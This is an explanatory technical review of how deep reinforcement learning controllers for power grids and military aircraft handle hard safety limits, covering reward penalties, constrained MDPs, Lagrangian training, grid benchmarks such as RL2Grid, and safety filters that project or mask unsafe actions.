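# Hard safety constraints, policy verification and domain shift in deep reinforcement learning for power grids and defence systems

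## Learned controllers in power grids and military aircraft

Deep reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A neural network sends commands to a system, a scoring rule assigns points to the results, and a training program adjusts the network to raise the score. Researchers have tried this on electric power grids, where the commands switch equipment or change the output of generators, and on military aircraft, where they move the stick and throttle. In both settings, some limits must hold all the time. An overloaded line can disconnect and shift its load to neighbouring lines, and an aircraft that flies into the ground cannot be flown again to improve the controller. However, the scoring rule only assigns points and does not by itself enforce these limits.

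### How reinforcement learning works

The standard description treats control as a loop. At each time step, the controller, called the agent, reads the *state* of the system (for a grid, perhaps the voltage at every substation) and chooses an *action*. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a *reward*, a single number that grades the step. The rule that links states to actions is the *policy*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, a review by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines the policy as giving a probability for each possible action. This model is called a Markov decision process. In practice, the controller rarely has the full state and works from whatever the sensors supply.

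Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.95 for simulated air combat, so a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 8% as much as an immediate one. Two properties of this formula cause most of the safety problems. It is a sum, so a gain at one step can offset a loss at another, and it is an average, so a rare disaster may barely lower the result if most runs go well.

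In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes its numerical weights. Selmonaj and colleagues used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The current policy acts for a batch of steps while the program records every state, action and reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. Actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate become more probable, and worse ones less probable. A cap removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. The program then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) used a cruder method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*. Their program perturbs the weights in many random directions, runs simulated grid faults with each perturbed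 copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. In both methods, danger affects training only through the reward.

A policy that learns by trial and error acts almost at random early in training, and training can take millions of iterations, according to Yu and colleagues. For this reason, they consider it unacceptable to train a conventional algorithm on a live grid. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found few cases of training on real equipment, mainly in low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings. Aircraft programmes go through a longer sequence. According to Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, teams in the main American programme worked first in software alone, then with the flight hardware connected to a simulation,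 and only then in the air. Such policies therefore learn nearly everything from simulators.

### The grid and its limits

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When generation falls short, the large rotating generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America); a surplus raises it. Operators keep some reserve power ready to stop a frequency deviation and some to bring the frequency back to nominal. Voltage is more local than frequency and varies from one *bus* (a node where lines, generators or loads connect) to the next. Operators typically keep it within 5% of its nominal value, written as 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u.), where 1 p.u. is the nominal voltage. Each line also has a thermal limit, because too much current heats the conductor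 enough to damage the line or make it sag.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of transmission grids in the EU, also contains the N-1 criterion. Under this criterion, the grid must stay within operational limits after a contingency, such as the loss of one line or generator. Informally, the grid must survive the loss of any one component, but the rule formally covers a list of contingencies that each operator draws up. A grid is in the alert state when all its voltages and flows are within limits but the available remedies would not suffice for at least one listed contingency. It enters the emergency state when a limit is violated. Operators must simulate the listed contingencies at least once every 15 minutes, and a learned controller that reacts only to present measurements has no equivalent of that check.

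Su and colleagues distinguish this steady-state security from dynamic stability, which is the grid's ability to settle after a large disturbance. A policy can maintain one while compromising the other.

Researchers have given learned controllers tasks that differ considerably in speed and in what is at stake. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, surveys applications from frequency regulation to demand management and finds that their safety requirements differ. In frequency control, the policy adjusts generators or batteries to correct an imbalance between supply and demand. Voltage control relies on local devices. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) use a policy that switches capacitor banks and sets battery output on a simulated 13-node distribution network. Redispatch relieves a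 congested line by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. Topology actions relieve it by switching lines or busbars to reroute power. They cost little, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. The RL2Grid benchmark tests learned policies on both redispatch and topology actions.

Load shedding is a last resort in which the operator disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Today relays do this by fixed rules, cutting load in steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold. Vu and colleagues point out that the relays at different substations do not communicate and so tend to cut more than necessary. Learning is attractive here because a policy that uses measurements from several buses at once might cut less.

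### Military flight

Most of the public evidence on learned fighter control goes back to Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its precursor, the AlphaDogfight Trials, tested simulated aircraft in one-on-one combat at close range. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe eight finalists, whose entries ranged from hand-written rules to end-to-end machine learning. Their own entry used a high-level policy to choose among several specialised policies. DARPA started with the dogfight because human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to escort missions or the suppression of air defences.

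The learned policy usually sends commands to the aircraft's flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. The F-16 is deliberately unstable, and without this computer it would not return to steady flight after a disturbance. When a pilot moves the stick, the computer calculates how far to deflect the surfaces. In the open-source F-16 simulator that Search built, the learned policy takes the pilot's place. It receives distance readings to nearby walls and, optionally, 16 numbers such as roll, pitch, airspeed and position, and it commands stick, rudder and throttle.

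Other published tasks concern what an aircraft must avoid. Collision avoidance keeps it away from the ground and other aircraft, and a geofence is a virtual boundary it must not cross. Drones flying in a group must keep a minimum distance from one another. These requirements are fairly easy to write as inequalities on position and distance, so they suit formal analysis better than the goal of winning a fight does. Similarly, the walls of a tunnel in Search's simulator can represent altitude tolerances, the edge of permitted airspace or the zone covered by a missile battery.

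Much military work remains unpublished. Search mentions that large defence contractors own detailed simulators that most research teams cannot use because their distribution is restricted. Academic papers use simpler simulators. The one used by Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, keeps every aircraft at a constant altitude. The absence of a public result is therefore weak evidence about what a defence ministry or contractor has achieved.

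### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

The easiest way to tell a learning algorithm about a limit is to subtract points when the controller breaks it. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical reward for a grid:

reward = −(energy lost + λ × violation)

The violation term covers line ratings and voltage limits, and the designer chooses its weight, λ. Because the formula combines energy and safety into a single score, a policy scores higher by breaking a limit whenever doing so saves more than λ times the violation.

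In a load-shedding experiment by Vu and colleagues on a simulated 39-bus grid, a policy penalised for low voltage still violated the voltage standard. The standard required voltages to recover to 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the end of a fault, to 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. After a short circuit at bus 4, a fault on which the policy had trained, buses 7, 8 and 18 missed the half-second deadline, and buses 8 and 18 also missed the 1.5-second one. The baseline reward deducted 1,000 points for any voltage below 0.95, but only from four seconds after the fault had cleared. Until then, the policy lost points in proportion to how far voltages fell short and for every unit of load it disconnected, so it could score better by accepting a late recovery than by disconnecting more load. When the training program doubled the weight on safety after each violation and halved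 it otherwise, the new policy met all the deadlines in the same test. This improvement was tested on only two simulated faults.

Reward functions for aircraft have the same weakness. In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), a simulated combat drone gains 100 points for shooting down its opponent and loses 100 for being shot down or for leaving the permitted altitude range. Suppose one manoeuvre wins 30% of the time and otherwise breaks the altitude limit, while another stays within the limit, wins 20% of the time and otherwise gets the drone shot down. The expected scores are −40 and −60, so a policy that maximises this reward chooses the first manoeuvre, even though it breaks the limit 70% of the time.

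Selmonaj and colleagues knew of this problem and chose their rewards to prevent it. An aircraft in their simulator earned between 1 and 2 points for a kill and lost 5 for crossing the edge of the map, so even two perfect kills could not offset a crossing. Three could, and they later ran the trained policies in fights of up to five against five. They also trained a separate policy for escaping. When they added a bonus of 0.1 points for each step that an aircraft spent both fast and far from its enemies, the aircraft flew out of the area more often. Fifty such steps, out of a possible 300, offset the whole boundary penalty. Discounting weakens the penalty further, since a loss of 5 points counts as only 0.38 from 50 steps away. The researchers attributed the poorer results to bonuses that could leave the total positive despite a penalty. They noticed the extra crossings by watching replays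 and published no count, so the size of the effect is unclear. The version without bonuses worked best, but it still only discourages crossings and does not prevent them.

A controller trained with a smooth penalty can still exceed a voltage limit, however large the penalty's weight. Suppose each additional 1 p.u. of voltage earns one point, because higher voltage reduces losses, and the penalty above 1.05 p.u. is λ times the square of the excess. The best voltage is then 1.05 + 1/(2λ) p.u., which is 1.10 p.u. for λ = 10 and 1.055 p.u. for λ = 100, and it stays above the limit for any finite λ. *CSPO* (2026) states the general result that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the original constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. Penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it at a finite weight, but only under further conditions. Very large weights also make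 the training signal noisier and the policy over-cautious. Akter and Nazaripouya describe the same trade-off in voltage control, where a small weight leaves persistent violations and a large one discourages exploration.

Sometimes no intermediate penalty weight works either. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. The correct answer is where sin x equals the limit. A fixed penalty changes the problem to minimising cos x + c sin x. The minimum is then at π/2, the worst possible violation, for any c below 1, and at 0, the most cautious point, for any c above 1, so tuning c never gives the correct answer.

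Another variant lets the penalty grow without bound as the system approaches the limit. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) subtracted from the reward a term proportional to 1/(V − 0.95)², where V is the voltage, and used lower thresholds just after a fault. They argued that because training raises the expected reward, the term must stay finite, and so voltages stay within bounds with probability one. The argument fails because a simulator advances in discrete steps, so a voltage can cross the threshold between steps while the term stays finite. The threshold also jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 p.u. a third of a second after the fault clears, which leaves a bus at 0.75 p.u. below the threshold even though its voltage hasn't changed. The term even shrinks as the voltage falls further below the threshold,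 from 10,000 at 0.94 p.u. to 100 at 0.85 p.u. Su and colleagues class barrier terms among the methods that encourage compliance but cannot guarantee it, which seems right for a barrier that exists only in the reward.

### Enforcement, proof and transfer

If the reward cannot forbid an action, the first question about a learned controller is whether something else enforces the limits at every step, whatever the network proposes. Limits on the action itself are easy to enforce. For example, a designer can cap the command to a battery at its rated power. According to Su and colleagues, limits on the resulting state, such as the voltage at a distant bus, are harder to enforce because the state depends nonlinearly on the command.

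It then matters whether anyone has proved the trained policy safe or only observed it behaving well. Selmonaj and colleagues evaluated their policies over 1,000 simulated fights, a respectable number for the field. Yet even 1,000 runs without failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Search cites US Air Force Test Center guidance under which a risk counts as negligible at one in ten million.

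Either result may not hold outside the simulator. A mechanism that predicts the effect of an action relies on a model of the system, and a proof about the controlled system is a proof about such a model. Su and colleagues warn that constraints that hold in theory may fail in deployment, because the simulated grid differs from the real one and because future wind, sunshine and customer demand are uncertain.

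## What makes a constraint hard

Engineers can write the same limit as several formulas, and a policy may satisfy one while violating another. For a power line with a thermal limit, let the *cost* cₜ be 1 if the line is overloaded at step t and 0 otherwise, and let C be the total cost over a day. Engineers could then limit the average of C, limit the probability that C exceeds some threshold, or require every cₜ to be 0.

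### Four kinds of constraint

Most research on safe reinforcement learning restricts the average. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the policy maximises its expected return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where the designer chooses the threshold d. Costs add up in the same way as rewards, but the program keeps a separate account for each type of danger. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the model to Eitan Altman, who showed that the best policy may have to choose some of its actions at random in order to meet the thresholds exactly.

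Suppose a policy overloads the line on only one day in a hundred, but for 100 steps that day. Without discounting, its expected cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per day, so it meets a threshold of 1. But with five-minute steps, the bad day includes more than eight hours of overload, enough to lose the line and risk a blackout. A policy that overloads the line for one step every day has the same expected cost but is far less dangerous.

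The CMDP can even favour the dangerous policy. Suppose a cautious way of running the grid earns 10 points a day with no overloads, and a reckless way earns 20 points with 100 overloaded steps. If these are the only options and the threshold is an average of one overloaded step a day, the best solution is to be reckless on a random 1% of days, which earns 10.1 points a day on average. Better training would not remove the bad days, because they are part of the optimal solution.

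A *chance constraint* restricts the probability of a violation:

P(C > 0) ≤ δ

The policy with one bad day in a hundred passes if δ is 5% and fails if δ is 0.1%. This formula ignores severity, so the policy that overloads the line for one step every day fails for any δ below 100%, even though it is less dangerous.

Tail-risk constraints take severity into account. The most common one uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst days:

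CVaR₉₅(C) = average of C over the worst 5% of days ≤ d

The average cost over the worst 5% of days is 20 for the policy with rare long overloads, because one in five of those days has a cost of 100 and the others have none. The average is 1 for the policy with daily short overloads. A threshold of 5 would therefore reject the first policy and accept the second, but it would still permit some overloads.

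A stricter formula allows none:

cₜ = 0 at every step t, with probability one

Kushwaha and colleagues call this an instantaneous constraint. They describe it as challenging for learning and note that engineers often enforce it with an external mechanism such as a safety filter. "With probability one" refers to the model's probabilities, so if a simulator never disconnects two lines at once, a policy that would fail after a double outage can still satisfy the formula.

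The strictest version does without probabilities. The designer lists the disturbances that the system must withstand, as a set W, and requires

cₜ = 0 at every step t, for every sequence of disturbances in W

For a grid, W might contain the loss of any one line on the operator's contingency list, together with any wind forecast error of up to 10%. The N-1 criterion has this form. The guarantee covers nothing outside W, and a larger W may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint.

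A constraint is hard if it must hold at every step of every run. A chance constraint, a CVaR limit or a CMDP with a positive threshold therefore does not express a hard constraint, however little violation it permits.

### Lagrangian training

The usual way to train a policy on a CMDP is to turn the constraints into penalties whose weights the program adjusts by itself. It maximises

L = J_R − Σ λᵢ(V_Cᵢ − τᵢ)

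where J_R is the expected return, V_Cᵢ is the expected total of cost i, and τᵢ is its threshold. The *multiplier* λᵢ is zero or positive, and Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the price of violating constraint i. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts for a batch of steps, and the program records the rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates each expected total cost V_Cᵢ from these records.
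3. It improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward minus λᵢ times each cost.
4. It adds α(V_Cᵢ − τᵢ) to each λᵢ, where α is a small step size, and sets λᵢ to zero if the result is negative.

If the threshold is 1, the measured cost is 3 and α is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2. If the cost drops below 1, the multiplier falls. Vu and colleagues used a cruder version of the same idea, an adjustable safety weight, for load shedding.

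The search does not always converge. In the example of cautious and reckless grid operation, the penalised scores are 10 and 20 − 100λ, which are equal at λ = 0.1. Below that value, operating recklessly every day scores highest, and above it, operating cautiously every day does. A reckless batch raises λ by 99α and a cautious one lowers it by only α, so training has about one reckless batch for every 99 cautious ones. The average cost over training meets the threshold exactly, but if training stops on a reckless batch, the final policy is the reckless one. A neural network changes more gradually, but *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also describes multiplier updates as unstable in practice, because they are sensitive to the shifting balance between reward and safety.

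In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues published *constrained policy optimisation*, a method designed to stay within the threshold throughout training. Before each update, the program estimates how changing the network's weights would affect return and cost. It considers only small updates that keep the predicted cost below the threshold, and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. Violations still occur because the predictions come from a limited sample, and the constraint applies only to the expected cost. The method is now a standard baseline. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of five algorithms tested on industrial planning problems.

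Hao and colleagues do not use the multiplier. When the update that raises the reward conflicts with the one that lowers the risk, their program removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. They prove that a small enough step then improves both. In an emergency-braking test, the trained policy broke no limit from any state they evaluated, and its average performance was within about 1% of the optimum. The proof assumes that the effect of each weight on reward and risk is known exactly, but real training can only estimate it.

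A designer who wants a hard constraint can set the threshold of a CMDP to zero. In theory this is exact, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. But it works poorly with Lagrangian training. The measured cost can never be below the threshold, so step 4 can raise the multiplier but never lower it, and one violation early in training permanently raises the penalty. Later, as violations become rare, Hao and colleagues point out that the cost gives the program little to learn from. A batch in which the line stayed at 99% of its limit has the same cost as one in which it stayed at 50%.

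### Grid2Op, L2RPN and RL2Grid

The main public tests of these methods on transmission grids use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission system operator. It computes the power flows after each action and models line capacities, limits on how fast generators can change their output, and waiting times before a disconnected line can be reconnected. RTE first used it for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the robustness track of the 2020 competition, in which an adversary disconnected lines more or less at random in one region of a 118-bus grid.

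The competition results are hard to compare because entrants chose their own inputs and small sets of actions, and each competition used different data. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) set out to standardise the problem in *RL2Grid*. The team included staff of RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. RL2Grid has 39 tasks and seven base grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 tasks the policy changes the grid's topology, and in the other seven it adjusts generators and batteries. The difficulty of the topology tasks varies with the number of actions available, from 50 preselected actions to more than 73,000. Each run covers a month in five-minute steps, or about 8,000 decisions, and ends early if generation cannot meet demand or part of the grid becomes disconnected. The *survival rate* is the share of the month completed before the run ends.

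The researchers also created 64 constrained tasks by adding either of two constraints to each topology task. The first covers load shedding and islanding (the separation of part of the grid from the rest). It adds 1 for each step in which generation is below demand and 1 for each step in which an island has formed, and the total must be zero. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that real operators treat these as instantaneous limits, but say they made them cumulative to suit popular algorithms. The second constraint adds 1 for each overloaded line at each step and 1 for each line that an overload has disconnected, and the total for the month must stay below a positive threshold. The appendix gives the thresholds as 0 for overloads and 50 for load shedding and islanding, the reverse of the main text. The appendix labels are probably swapped, because a run ends at the first shortage or island,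 so its total for load shedding and islanding can never exceed 2.

Unconstrained policies already found the tasks difficult. The table shows survival rates for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on topology tasks with 50 actions.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
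| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The two rules imitate human operators. Under the idle rule, the policy acts only when a line exceeds 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule also returns altered substations to their original layout, one at a time, while every line is below that level. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised the survival rate of another common algorithm, the deep Q-network, from 0.07 to 0.86, so this simple rule mattered more there than the choice of algorithm. On the larger grids, no combination that the researchers tested on these tasks lasted a third of the month on average.

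The survival rate is also an average, so a value of 0.99 could mean that every month ended about seven hours early or that one month in a hundred collapsed at the start. It does not count violations, such as the line overloads that the researchers found under the unconstrained policies.

The researchers tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on the grid with 14 substations. It controlled the grid poorly and still often exceeded the thresholds. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained policies, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the difficulty of optimising under constraints. The evidence is limited to one algorithm on one small grid, with 48 hours of computing per run, and the researchers were still looking for better settings. Their discount factor of 0.9 may have contributed to the poor results, since it gives an overload two hours ahead only 8% of the weight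 of an immediate one.

A successor benchmark, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. In it, several policies share a grid and each controls its own group of substations, much as real operators divide their territory into zones. On two years of test data for the grid with 14 substations, unconstrained multi-agent PPO achieved a survival rate of 0.79, compared with 0.38 for a single PPO policy and 0.18 for doing nothing. A Lagrangian constraint on load shedding and islanding reduced the multi-agent rate to 0.19, and one on overloads reduced it to 0.04. Under the same constraints, the single policy's rate fell to 0.04 and 0.01 respectively.

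Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues nevertheless call the constraint satisfaction of these policies promising. For overloads, this may partly be an artefact of the formula, which adds up overloads only while the grid is running. A policy can keep its monthly total low by causing an early blackout, and a survival rate of 0.04 means that the average run lasted little more than a day. A designer could avoid this by counting every step after a blackout as a violation.

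The idle rule also proved less reliable than the earlier results suggested. During training on the same topology task, multi-agent PPO kept the grid running for about 84% of a run, but adding the rule reduced this to about 20%. The researchers think the policies get too little practice at coordinating because they act only in emergencies. The rule worked well when the policies adjusted generators instead. With the rule, a single PPO policy on the grid with 118 substations survived for 67% of the test runs on average, compared with 29% for doing nothing.

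Newer work on Grid2Op has explored other ways to improve survival. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) tested graph neural networks and found that a compact graph of substations outperformed more detailed graphs on the 14-bus grid. The baseline in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) is adapted from the 2023 L2RPN winner, which relies on safety heuristics. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) enforces the constraints separately from training, using a shield that acts while the policy is operating, though the reward still penalises overloads and collapse.

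### Limits that are difficult to define

Even the strict formulas do not specify what should hold at every step. Power balance, for example, is an equality, and a neural network that sets the output of each generator will almost never satisfy it exactly, so taken literally the constraint fails at almost every step. Simulators handle this in different ways. In one SafeOR-Gym task, the simulator adds imaginary "slack" generation to balance each bus, and penalises both this slack and any remaining mismatch. RL2Grid only checks whether generation is below demand, so a surplus does not violate its constraint. On a real grid any mismatch shifts the frequency, so the limit that a controller can violate is an inequality, such as a permitted frequency range.

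Thermal limits have the opposite problem, because a violation may be harmless if it is short. A conductor takes time to heat up, and Grid2Op disconnects a line only after several overloaded steps (more than two in RL2Grid, more than three in its successor). A ban on all overloads would be stricter than necessary. A monthly total is too loose, since it treats 50 separate overloads and one continuous overload of 50 steps as equal. A better formula counts consecutive steps. Let nₜ be the number of steps for which a line has been continuously overloaded, reset to zero whenever the flow returns below the limit, and require

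nₜ ≤ 2 at every step t

A hard constraint can allow brief overloads by limiting how long they last. Grid2Op counts how long each line has been overloaded, so the policy can see how much time it has left. The count rises at the same rate whether a line is at 101% or 180% of its limit. A model of the conductor's temperature would distinguish the two cases, but it would need data on wind and air temperature.

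Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 130 MW after its neighbour has failed, and the generators at the receiving end can take over at most 15 MW within one step. If no switching action helps, the flow can fall only to 115 MW unless the operator disconnects 15 MW of customer demand. If a second constraint forbids load shedding, one of the two must be broken. The designer therefore has to rank the limits in advance, for instance by preferring a short overload to load shedding, and load shedding to a cascade. Such conflicts become more likely as more limits apply together. In the dispatch task of *PowerZooJax* (2026), a policy has to respect generator ramp limits, minimum running times, line ratings and reserve requirements, all at each of 48 half-hourly steps.

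A conflict of this kind often becomes inevitable before any limit is broken. An aircraft in a steep dive may be above its minimum altitude and still be unable to pull out in time. Hao and colleagues therefore distinguish the *safe set*, the states that satisfy all limits now, from the *feasible set* of a policy, the states from which that policy will satisfy them for ever:

P(every limit holds at every future step | current state is s) = 1

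A filter that checks only whether the next state is safe can let the system leave the feasible set undetected. The standard remedy is to keep the system inside a control invariant set, where every state has at least one allowed action that keeps the system in the set. A hard constraint must therefore also specify the states in which the system may start, because from some states no controller can prevent a violation.

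The designer's list of constraints may also be incomplete. RL2Grid has no exhaustive N-1 check, and its random outages test only a sample of the possible failures. RL2Grid also notes that real operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and that engineers disagree about how often switches can operate without wearing out. The multi-agent version leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment. A policy could score zero on every cost in these benchmarks and still damage a real grid. In SafeOR-Gym's generator-scheduling task, ramp limits are constraints but unmet demand only reduces the reward, so an algorithm that respects all constraints may still leave customers without power.

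Some military rules, unlike altitude limits and geofences, cannot be written as a formula. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the policy's inputs may not include relevant facts, such as who is inside a building. A programmer can substitute something measurable, such as a minimum distance from every hospital on a list, and software can enforce that distance at every step. A strike that keeps this distance may still be unlawful if the list is out of date or civilians have taken shelter somewhere else.

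## Correcting a proposed action before it is carried out

A hard constraint applies at every step, so the most direct way to enforce one is to check each action when the policy proposes it. A safety filter takes the proposed action ã, predicts the state that would follow, and passes on an action a that keeps the predicted state within its limits. The simplest filters predict only one step ahead. They differ in the actions and limits they can handle, and nearly all of them rely on accurate predictions to keep the actual state within its limits.

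### Masking discrete actions

When a policy chooses from a list of actions, as in topology control, the program can remove the forbidden ones before the choice. The network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Action masking* replaces the score of every forbidden action with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes zero and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask excludes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

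Masking is exact when the program can determine with certainty which actions are forbidden. Some rules need only a lookup, such as the waiting time in Grid2Op before a controller can reconnect a line. A rule about consequences, such as "no line may be overloaded afterwards", needs a power-flow calculation for every candidate action. *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* (2025) reports that a conventional calculation for a 118-bus grid takes 23 milliseconds. At that speed, checking the 73,000 actions in RL2Grid's largest set one after another would take about 28 minutes, but the simulated grid advances every five minutes. Faster solvers and parallel computers shorten this, but checking only the action that the policy proposes, or a short list of alternatives, takes much less computation.

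A mask can also exclude every action, for example after an outage. The program then has to rely on the designer's ranking of the limits.

### The nearest safe action

Continuous commands cannot be listed one by one. Voltage control with solar inverters is a typical case. The inverters can inject or absorb *reactive power* (measured in megavolt-amperes reactive, MVAr) to raise or lower the local voltage. Strong sun around noon pushes voltages up in some places. Su and colleagues consider the problem well suited to projection and safety layers because it is straightforward to formulate.

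The *safety layer* comes from Gal Dalal and colleagues, who published *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* in 2018. They first record how a limited quantity c, such as a voltage, responds to arbitrary actions, and train a small network to estimate its sensitivity g to each command. The prediction for the next step is then linear in the action:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g · a

The layer looks for the action closest to ã whose prediction stays at or below the limit C. If only one limit matters, the answer is a formula:

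λ = max(0, (c(now) + g · ã − C) / (g · g))

a = ã − λg

Suppose the voltage is 1.03 p.u., the limit is 1.05, and the model gives a sensitivity of 0.02 p.u. per MVAr. The policy proposes injecting 2 MVAr more, which the model predicts would raise the voltage to 1.07. The formula gives λ = 0.02/0.0004 = 50 and a corrected injection of a = 2 − 50 × 0.02 = 1 MVAr, which puts the predicted voltage at the 1.05 limit.

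If the true sensitivity is 0.025, however, the same 1 MVAr raises the voltage to 1.055, above the limit. At the next step the layer measures 1.055 and, if the policy proposes no change, withdraws 0.25 MVAr, which lowers the voltage to about 1.049. Feedback therefore corrects the error quickly, but only after the voltage has violated the hard constraint. A designer who knows that the sensitivity lies between 0.015 and 0.025 can use the higher value for injections. The layer then allows only 0.8 MVAr, which keeps the voltage at or below 1.05 over the whole range but leaves some of the inverter's capacity unused when the true sensitivity is lower.

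Dalal and colleagues reported no violations in simulated tasks where a ball or a spacecraft had to stay inside a region, and where penalties in the reward had failed. These systems respond smoothly and have few limits. On a grid, neighbouring voltages tend to rise together, and the formula fails when two limits bind at once. For example, suppose two buses are at 1.03 p.u. and each has an inverter that raises its own bus by 0.02 p.u. per MVAr and the other bus by 0.01. If the policy proposes 2 MVAr from each inverter, the predicted voltage at both buses is 1.09 p.u. Applying the formula to the first bus reduces the outputs to 0.4 and 1.2 MVAr, which brings that bus to the 1.05 limit but leaves the second at 1.058.

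The general remedy is to solve the projection as a *quadratic programme*, which minimises the squared distance to the proposed action subject to any number of linear limits:

minimise ‖a − ã‖² subject to Ga ≤ h

Each row of G and h represents one limit. In the example with two buses, the solution is 0.67 MVAr from each inverter, and the predicted voltage at both buses is 1.05. A solver returns the exact nearest action whenever the limits are linear and compatible. Related solvers handle other convex limits, such as the disc P² + Q² ≤ S², which bounds an inverter's combined active power P and reactive power Q by its rating S. If no action satisfies every limit, the programme has no solution. Designers often add slack variables that allow violations with a heavy penalty, but this makes the hard constraint soft again.

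A filter that predicts only one step ahead works for voltage, because voltage responds to reactive power within that step. It fails for the aircraft in a steep dive. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, pulling up with a net upward acceleration of 4 g takes about 127 metres of height, but a one-step filter that acts ten times a second predicts a drop of only about 10 metres, so it intervenes too late. Limits of this kind need filters that predict further ahead.

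### Networks whose outputs are always feasible

Projection corrects a forbidden action after the network has produced it. Another approach builds the limits into the output layer so that the network cannot produce one. This is easy for a simple range, because a squashing function can map any number to a value between −1 and 1, which is then rescaled to the device's range.

Daniel Tabas and Baosen Zhang extended the idea to several linked limits in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2022). The network first produces a point v inside a box whose sides run from −1 to 1. The *gauge map* then stretches or shrinks v, without changing its direction, until the box fits the permitted region:

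a = a₀ + (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) v

In this formula, a₀ is a point inside the permitted region, ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute component of v, and γ(v) is the factor that scales the region, measured from a₀, so that its edge passes through v. At v = 0 the action is a₀. A point 60% of the way from the centre of the box to its edge lands 60% of the way from a₀ to the edge of the region. If an inverter may inject from −2 to 1 MVAr and a₀ is zero, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.5 MVAr and an output of −0.5 becomes −1 MVAr.

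For linear limits, computing γ takes a few multiplications and a maximum, so the controller needs no solver while it runs. The region must be bounded and convex, and the method needs a point in its interior. If the region changes with the state, finding that point can require an optimisation. Tabas and Zhang used the map for frequency control on a modified 9-bus grid. Their controller kept the frequency within limits for a bounded range of disturbances, at a lower cost than a robust linear controller with the same guarantee. The guarantee holds because they chose a region containing only actions that leave a safe action available at the next step.

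Neither a box nor a gauge map deals well with equalities such as power balance, because a region defined by an equality has no interior. Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter addressed this in *DC3* (2021), short for deep constraint completion and correction. The method has two parts:

1. *Completion*: the network chooses only some of the variables, and the program calculates the rest from the equalities.
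2. *Correction*: if the result breaks an inequality, the program adjusts the network's variables in small steps that reduce the violation, and recalculates the others each time.

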